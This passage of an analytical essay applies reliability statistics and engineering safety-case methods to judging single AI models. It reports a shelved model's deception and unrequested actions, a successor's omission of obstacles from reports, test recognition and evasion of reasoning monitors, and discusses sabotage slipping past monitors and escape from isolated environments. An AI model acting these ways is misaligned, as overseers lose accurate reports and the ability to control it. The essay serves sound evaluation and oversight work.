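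In general, let π be the share of runs that produce flawed models, a the probability that a flawed model passes and b the probability that a sound one does. Then

P(flawed | passed) = πa / (πa + (1 − π)b)

The test helps only to the extent that a is smaller than b. With π at 10% and b at 95%, the results are:

| Chance that a flawed model passes | Probability that a released model is flawed |
|---|---|
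| 20% | 2.3% |
| 60% | 6.6% |
| 95% | 10.0% |
| 99% | 10.4% |

In the third row, the test cannot detect the flaw, so it rejects flawed and sound models equally often. Of the 1,000 runs, 95 flawed and 855 sound models pass, so 10% of the passing models are flawed, the same share as before the test. For example, a developer might reject many models for giving dangerous chemical advice without changing the share that would sabotage a customer's code, if the two flaws are unrelated.

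In the last row, the flaw makes a model slightly more likely to pass. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test might avoid the clumsy mistakes that sometimes make sound models fail. Selecting models that pass then makes the flaw more common among released models than among all trained models.

Choosing the best of several candidates has a different effect. Take the earlier recipe, whose models fail in 10% of uses on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. The developer trains ten models, tests each in 300 trials and releases the one with the lowest measured failure rate. If rates are roughly normally distributed, that model's measured rate will average about 4.7% and its true rate about 6.0%. Its score was the lowest partly because it is better than the others and partly by chance, so the population average overstates its failure rate and its own score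 understates it.

If the ten candidates are late checkpoints of a single run, they may hardly differ. If each has a true failure rate of 10%, the lowest of the ten measured rates would still average about 7.3%, and the apparent improvement would be entirely due to chance.

The developer can remove this bias by testing the chosen model again on fresh inputs. *Identically Trained Language Models* used the same remedy when selecting the prompts that worked best on a model. It chose them using half of the model's answers and measured their success on the other half, so the luck that helped a prompt get chosen did not also inflate its measured success.

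### Retraining until a model passes

A developer whose model fails the test can rerun the recipe with new seeds until a model passes. If the developer knows that 10% of runs are flawed, the number of attempts doesn't affect the chance that the released model is flawed. That model is always a random draw from the models that pass, and 2.3% of those are flawed.

Usually, though, the developer does not know what share of runs are flawed, and each rejection is evidence that the share is high. Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that the recipe produces flawed models 10% or 90% of the time. If the first model passes, the probability that it is flawed is 17%. If the first three models fail and the fourth passes the same test, the probability that the fourth is flawed is 64%. This is because the three failures make the 90% rate very likely, and at that rate about two thirds of the models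 that pass are flawed.

An outsider who sees only the final test report cannot tell these cases apart. To interpret a pass, the outsider also needs to know how many models the developer rejected and why.

Testing the same model again until it passes is worse than retraining. If the test's errors are independent each time and the developer allows every model three attempts, a flawed model has a 49% chance of passing at least once, and the probability that a released model is flawed rises from 2.3% to 5.1%. Scores can vary widely between tests of identical weights. On 315 mathematics problems, one of Yang and colleagues' models followed a tutor's guidance to the right answer 56.5% of the time in one test and 95.2% in the next. They attributed the change to rounding differences that altered borderline answers, and found stable scores on the full set of 879 problems.

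Changing the recipe after each failure has less predictable effects, because each attempt then comes from a new population. The change might make flawed models rarer, but it might also teach them to pass the test without removing the flaw, which would move the developer down the table from 2.3% towards 10%.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI rejected a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had been due in October for use in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the cancellation on 28 September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked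 to do without checking back. The second problem was especially relevant because the model's main expected advance over GPT-6 Astra was in handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. This looks like retraining until a model passes, but the version numbers do not show how OpenAI made the second model, and the answer affects what GPT-6.1's failure implies:

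- If GPT-6.2 Astra was a rerun of GPT-6.1's recipe with a new seed, the failure is direct evidence that the recipe can produce deceptive models, and the calculation for repeated attempts applies.
- If OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra more training, the two models share a pretraining run and may have more detailed weaknesses in common than two separate runs would.
- If OpenAI used a new recipe, the failure says much less about GPT-6.2 Astra.

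Successive versions of Astra are poor substitutes for repeated draws from one recipe, because OpenAI changes its recipes and its standards. During a two-week pause in some of its training in the summer of 2026, OpenAI strengthened its alignment training and raised the thresholds its models had to meet. It paused some larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted a large run on 28 August. OpenAI also listed alignment improvements for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, ranging from the mix of pretraining data to how answers were graded in reinforcement learning.

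The cancellation also affects statistics about OpenAI's models in general. An average of the deception rates of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra leaves out the model that OpenAI rejected for deception. The average may be a reasonable first guess for the next release, because that model will also have to pass. It is likely to be too low for models that OpenAI's staff work with before a release decision. Ray quotes Jain as saying that the company wants development to be safe in both settings.

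The rejection shows that OpenAI's tests can catch some deceptive models, and that OpenAI acts on the result at some commercial cost. If a test has never rejected a model, we can't tell whether all the models were sound or the test could not detect their flaws. But one rejection is far too little evidence to estimate what share of deceptive models the tests catch.

That share may also differ for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time and therefore reads similar scores as a sign of decline.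 The results don't establish a decline, since a well-behaved model can also recognise a test, but greater test awareness makes it harder to rule out that flawed models pass nearly as often as sound ones.

OpenAI also altered GPT-6.2 Astra after testing showed that its resistance to jailbreaks had fallen, adjusting which high-risk requests the model would refuse. A repaired model is not a random draw even from the runs that pass, and the test that prompted the repair will tend to make the model look better than it is. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked the model against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and also ran new rounds of automated attacks. The new attacks are better evidence, because developers can fix known jailbreaks one at a time without making the model more robust in general.

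### Methods tested on other models

A developer that trains a frontier model only once has no other runs of the same recipe to test, so much of the evidence about that recipe comes from experiments on other models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas almost to zero. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

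Older Claude models misbehaved less on this test with the new training than without it, which supports a comparison between the two recipes. But the result doesn't show that the next Claude model will almost never misbehave, because that model will differ in size, data and reinforcement learning, and it will face situations unlike the fictional dilemmas.

The difference between the training and the test also matters. Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. A developer who looked only at the test would have approved a change that did little elsewhere. The advice training is more promising because advising other people is a different task from facing a dilemma oneself, so the improvement must have carried over from one task to the other. This does not show whether it would also carry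 over to a much more capable model.

We would like to know how much a method's effect varies between recipes. Measuring this requires repeating the experiment on many recipes, because repeating it with a hundred seeds on one model would only give a precise average for that model's recipe. *Identically Trained Language Models* tests an unusually broad set of 25 recipes, although it measures the effect of sharing a pretraining run rather than the effect of a safety method. Sharing a run raised the correlation between models' refusals in all 25, by between 0.145 and 0.209. If a 26th recipe were exchangeable with these, it would have a 1 in 26 chance, or about 4%, of showing the smallest increase.

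A frontier model is not exchangeable with the models from the 25 recipes. Those models all had 1 billion weights, and the developer of a larger model is deliberately doing something new. For example, a method that worked on several older Claude models might stop working when a new model is better at recognising tests.

When training runs are short, researchers can check whether a result carries over. Yang and colleagues chose most of their training settings through experiments on chess, then used them for English and mathematics without tuning them again. Their simulators beat GPT-5.4 in both subjects. The first stage of training took between 25 and 75 minutes on eight processors, so a failure would have wasted little time or compute. The developer of a frontier model has to carry settings over in the same way, but to a run that may take months.

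There is still a good case for relying on such experiments. The developer must choose between recipes with and without the method before the run, when there is no model to test, and a comparison on other models addresses that choice. At this stage the future model is also a random draw from its recipe, because nobody has yet selected it or rejected other candidates. Even though the developer will draw only once, they should prefer the recipe with better odds, just as someone buying a single lottery ticket should.

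Suppose experiments on older models suggest that a method cuts the share of flawed runs from 10% to 4%. The developer is 70% confident that this will hold for the new model, and otherwise expects no effect. The probability of a flawed run is then 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 10%, or 5.8%. If the model then passes the test that rejects 80% of flawed and 5% of sound models, the probability that it is flawed falls to 1.3%, compared with 2.3% without the method. Even a method with an uncertain effect is worth using if it costs little and is unlikely to do harm.

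The experiments are most useful for flaws that the release test cannot detect. Passing the test leaves the probability of such a flaw unchanged at 5.8%, so the whole improvement on 10% comes from the choice of recipe. But this requires that the researchers could detect the flaw in the models they experimented on, for instance because they had planted it. If they measured the method's success with the same kind of test that misses the flaw in the new model, the fall from 10% to 4% may mean only that more of the flawed models passed.

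## How do engineers argue for the reliability of one particular program?

Engineers who approve software for aircraft and nuclear reactors also have to judge a single product, often with much of their evidence from other products. Since the 1980s they have worked out how much a test record, a development process and a second program can each add to the case that the product is reliable. Most of this work predates language models, so applying it to them is an inference.

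### Random inputs and random programs

If a conventional program fails on an input once, it will normally fail on that input every time until somebody corrects the fault. Its probability of failure reflects uncertainty about which inputs will arrive, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity*. If we knew every input on which the program fails, and how often each one occurs, we could add up those frequencies to get its failure rate. This rate is the counterpart of p(θ*), except that a language model's sampled answers add a second source of randomness.

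The writing of the program is another source of randomness. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) imagined a population of programmers, real or "conceptual", who all write software to the same specification. A particular program is one draw from the programs they might have written. Averaging its failures over inputs gives that program's failure rate, and averaging over programs as well gives the population's. Eckhardt and Lee compared this to the difference between one hardware device and all devices of its type. They noted that engineers want a prediction for a particular device but usually base it on tests of other devices.

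### Why independently written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee asked how much reliability an aircraft gains from running several separately written versions of a program. Let d(x) be the share of all possible versions that fail on input x, which Littlewood and colleagues call the input's difficulty. (Eckhardt and Lee called it θ(x), but θ already stands for a model's weights.) A random version fails on a random input with probability E[d].

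Now draw two versions independently. On a given input x, both fail with probability d(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[d²] = E[d]² + Var(d)

The first term is what we would get if the versions failed independently. The second is positive unless all inputs are equally difficult. When one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, which makes the other version more likely to fail too.

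In each row of this invented example, a random version fails on 1% of inputs:

| Inputs on which any version fails | Share of versions that fail on those inputs | Chance that two versions both fail |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 100% | 1% |

In the third row, an engineer who assumed independence would underestimate joint failures by a factor of 50. Adding the second version would only halve the failure rate.

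When two models are tried on the same randomly chosen input, the covariance of their failures equals the variance of difficulty between inputs. This is the earlier formula for repeated tests of a single model, with inputs and models exchanged. Littlewood and Miller (1989) showed in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* that the choice of input and the choice of program play exactly parallel roles in the mathematics.

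A majority vote can even be less reliable than a single version. If 60% of versions fail on an input, a vote of three fails on it 65% of the time, and a vote of very many versions almost always fails. Voting helps only on inputs that most versions handle correctly.

In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Groups of three versions that decided by majority vote were still about ten times more reliable on average than single versions. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so the average did not justify a strong claim about any particular group.

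### Copies and retrained models as checks

A second copy of a program has the same design faults as the first, so it offers no protection against them, but it can help when a failure depends on temporary conditions. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two loosely synchronised copies of the same software. They survived 82% of the failures that software caused, because the two machines were rarely in exactly the same state.

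A copy of a language model has the same probability of failing on a given prompt as the original. A second sampled answer will avoid the failure half the time if that probability is 50%, but even a thousand more answers will all fail if it is 100%.

A retrained model is closer to an independently written version, but it would be a weak check on refusals, at least for models of the size tested in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. In that experiment, the rates at which two models from the same recipe failed to refuse had a corrected correlation of 0.811 across prompts. The covariance behind that figure is, on average, Var(d), so roughly four fifths of the variation between prompts in one model's rates comes from difficulty that all models from the recipe share.

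Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to versions developed by different methods. If methods A and B have difficulties d_A and d_B, then

P(both fail) = E[d_A] E[d_B] + Cov(d_A, d_B)

The covariance can be negative. Suppose half of A's versions fail on 2% of inputs, and half of B's fail on a different 2%. A version of A and a version of B then never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. If the two sets of inputs overlap by half, a randomly chosen pair fails together on an average of 0.25% of inputs.

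Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project, but they thought two different methods should usually beat two uses of the same method if the individual versions are equally reliable. The size of the advantage depends on whether the methods differ in ways that affect which inputs they fail on. In the refusal experiment, changing the pretraining data as well lowered the correlation only to 0.779. Those models still had the same architecture and safety training, so a checker from another developer might fail on a more distinct set of prompts. It might also be less reliable overall, which could cancel the benefit.

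An engineer cannot easily show by testing that versions of a program fail independently, either. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would still probably show no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would overstate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

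### How long must a program run without failing?

Civil aviation commonly requires less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This requirement is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

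Suppose a program has run for t hours without failing, and we want the probability that it will run for another s. Assume that it fails at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour, so that its chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). To represent ignorance, give every possible rate the same weight beforehand. After t clean hours each rate has a weight proportional to e^(−λt), because high rates would probably have produced a failure. The probability of surviving another s hours is therefore

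∫ e^(−λ(t+s)) dλ / ∫ e^(−λt) dλ = [1/(t + s)] / [1/t] = t/(t + s), with both integrals running from 0 to infinity

If s equals t, the probability is ½. A program that has run for a year without failure has an even chance of surviving another year, and about a 9% chance of surviving another ten. We would need to observe a program for a billion hours without failure before we could give it an even chance of surviving a billion more.

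The same reasoning applies when we count uses instead of hours. A language model that has passed 3,000 trials without a failure has about an even chance of passing 3,000 more, but only a 0.3% chance of passing a million.

"Ignorance" can be defined in more than one way, and another common definition, which gives low failure rates more weight, raises the chance of surviving another t from 50% to 71%. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that people can disagree about such details. But feasible tests are several orders of magnitude shorter than a billion hours, and no reasonable definition of ignorance closes that gap.

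Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would take about 1.14 million years of testing, on average, to fail for the first time. Testing 10,000 copies at once reduces this to 114 years. The copies' test hours can be added together because all the copies have the same faults, which is also why they are useless as backups.

Correcting faults during testing does not make the argument work. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would need 23 corrections to reach the aviation standard, and finding the last of those faults would by itself take about 340,000 years. A correction can also introduce a new fault, so Littlewood and colleagues recommend, as the conservative choice, treating a corrected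 program as new and counting only its failure-free running time since the last change.

Testing can support more modest requirements. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that about 46,000 trials without a failure give 99% confidence that a safety system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000. Engineers completed a test of this kind for the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England.

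AI developers can run millions of simulated conversations in parallel, so the number of trials is less of an obstacle. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that faster computers had already made very long simulated tests feasible for some software. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the judging of results can be trusted. This doubt is stronger for language models, because another model often does the judging. If that judge misses one harmful answer in ten, running more conversations will not lower its miss rate.

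### Conservative Bayesian inference

If testing from ignorance can't support a strong claim, some of the confidence has to come from elsewhere. One candidate is the record of the development process. Suppose a process has produced n products, all of which met their requirement, and we began with no idea how often it succeeds. Littlewood and Strigini give the probability that the next product will meet the requirement as

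(n + 1)/(n + 2)

After eight successes, this figure is 90%. They proposed starting from such a figure when testing the new product, but expected the combined evidence to be only somewhat stronger than either the figure or the tests alone.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, meaning a weight for every possible failure rate. The beta distributions used earlier for retrained copies are an example. Nobody can defend such a distribution in detail for a new product, and the result may depend on parts of it chosen for convenience. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues introduced in 2011, the assessor states only what they can defend, such as "I am 50% confident that this program has no faults". They then use the prior that gives the least favourable answer among all those that fit the statement.

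Let c be the confidence that the program is free of faults. In the worst case, all the remaining belief sits on a single failure rate λ, which we don't know. After t clean hours, the probability of surviving another s is

[c + (1 − c)e^(−λ(t+s))] / [c + (1 − c)e^(−λt)]

We try every failure rate λ and keep the lowest result. This worst case occurs at an intermediate λ, because a program with a very high failure rate would already have failed, and one with a very low rate would be unlikely to fail in the period we care about.

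| Further running time | Chance of survival, starting from ignorance | Lowest chance of survival, starting from 50% confidence in no faults |
|---|---|---|
| t | 50% | 83% |
| 10t | 9% | 60% |
| 100t | 1% | 52% |

Moderate confidence that a program has no faults can support a claim about its reliability over a period 100 times longer than the test, which test results alone cannot do. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that good engineering practice is better evidence that a program has no faults than that it has any particular failure rate, because the aim of such practice is to avoid and remove faults.

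A short control program may have no faults at all. Hardly anyone would say this of a language model or a self-driving car, so the assessor has to start from a weaker statement, such as confidence c that the failure rate is at most some very low figure ε. Suppose the requirement is a rate of at most b, which is higher than ε. The least favourable prior then puts c exactly at ε and the rest just above b. After t clean miles or hours, the confidence that the requirement is met is at least

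c e^(−εt) / [c e^(−εt) + (1 − c) e^(−bt)]

Xingyu Zhao and colleagues, among them Strigini, applied the method to autonomous vehicles in 2019. Road deaths in the United States occur roughly once in 100 million miles, so a test fleet would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to put the usual 95% upper limit at that rate. Suppose, in an invented case, that a company has some confidence from its development process that its car is at least ten times safer than this. To become 95% confident that the car meets the human standard, it would need:

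| Confidence before road tests that the car is ten times safer | Miles without a fatal crash |
|---|---|
| 10% | 571 million |
| 50% | 327 million |
| 90% | 83 million |

Strong evidence about the process greatly reduces the amount of driving needed, while weak evidence doesn't reduce it at all. The first two figures exceed 300 million because the table gives the confidence that the car is safe, which depends on what the company believed beforehand. The usual limit doesn't depend on those beliefs.

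I think the method is a clear improvement on an invented prior, but it can't supply the number c. By the rule for track records, a company would need eight earlier cars that were ten times safer than human drivers for c to reach 90%. Showing that just one of them was that safe would take about three billion miles of clean driving. In practice c will rest on engineering judgement, and the result is conservative only if that judgement is not too optimistic. The calculation also assumes that the company doesn't change the car's software during the test.

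### Safety cases for AI models

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, defines a safety case as a comprehensive, structured, evidence-based argument about risk. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but treats a full safety case as an aspiration. It doubts that the argument can yet be as rigorous as those used in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

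In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out measures for three stages of a model's life. During research, the company keeps models in isolated environments. When staff begin to use a model, the company tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, the company also guards against misuse. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection. According to the report, work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and a research job's output stops within 35 seconds of an order.

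A safety case built on such measures would combine premises about different things. The sorting below is mine, not OpenAI's:

| Premise | What it concerns | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained this way rarely try to evade oversight | The training recipe | Retrained copies, experiments on other models |
| The developer has fixed the causes of earlier incidents | The development process | Investigations, later models' records |
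| This model rarely tries to evade oversight | One set of weights | Tests of that model |
| A research model cannot reach the internet | The environment | Inspection, attempts to break out |
| Staff can stop a job within 35 seconds | The environment | Drills |
| Monitors catch this model's harmful actions | The model and the monitors together | Tests on harmful actions by this model |

The first two premises are about the process. They can supply the value of c in conservative Bayesian inference, but they cannot replace the tests of the product that the third premise requires.

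Premises about the environment have a different advantage, because if an isolated network contains the model whatever it does, it does not matter which member of the population of runs the developer has drawn. The masking condition in physics has a similar effect. But a more capable model may find a way out that a weaker one would miss, so a developer should repeat the attempts to break out with each new model. The 35 seconds also begin only when somebody or something gives the order, so a drill can confirm the delay but does not show how likely anyone is to notice the problem.

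The last premise can lead to the mistake that Eckhardt and Lee described. Suppose a model attempts sabotage in one task in 10,000, and its monitor misses 1% of the sabotage that testers plant. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of one undetected case in a million tasks. But the model may attempt sabotage mostly in situations where the monitor is more likely to miss it. If the monitor misses half of those attempts, the true rate is one in 20,000, 50 times higher. The monitor's average miss rate on planted sabotage is not evidence about whether this happens, so the developer has to test the model and monitor together on the model's own bad behaviour.

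Premises about the product also depend on knowing which product they describe. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer give an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights. Staff could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The auditor could use the hash to confirm that the model in use is the one the developer tested.

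The proposal also considers starting the timed period at an earlier checkpoint that is "sufficiently similar" to the final one. This would save time, but the safety case would then also have to assume, as it does after any update, that the remaining training left the tested behaviour nearly unchanged. The developer could support that assumption with a record of how much the same kind of training had changed earlier models.
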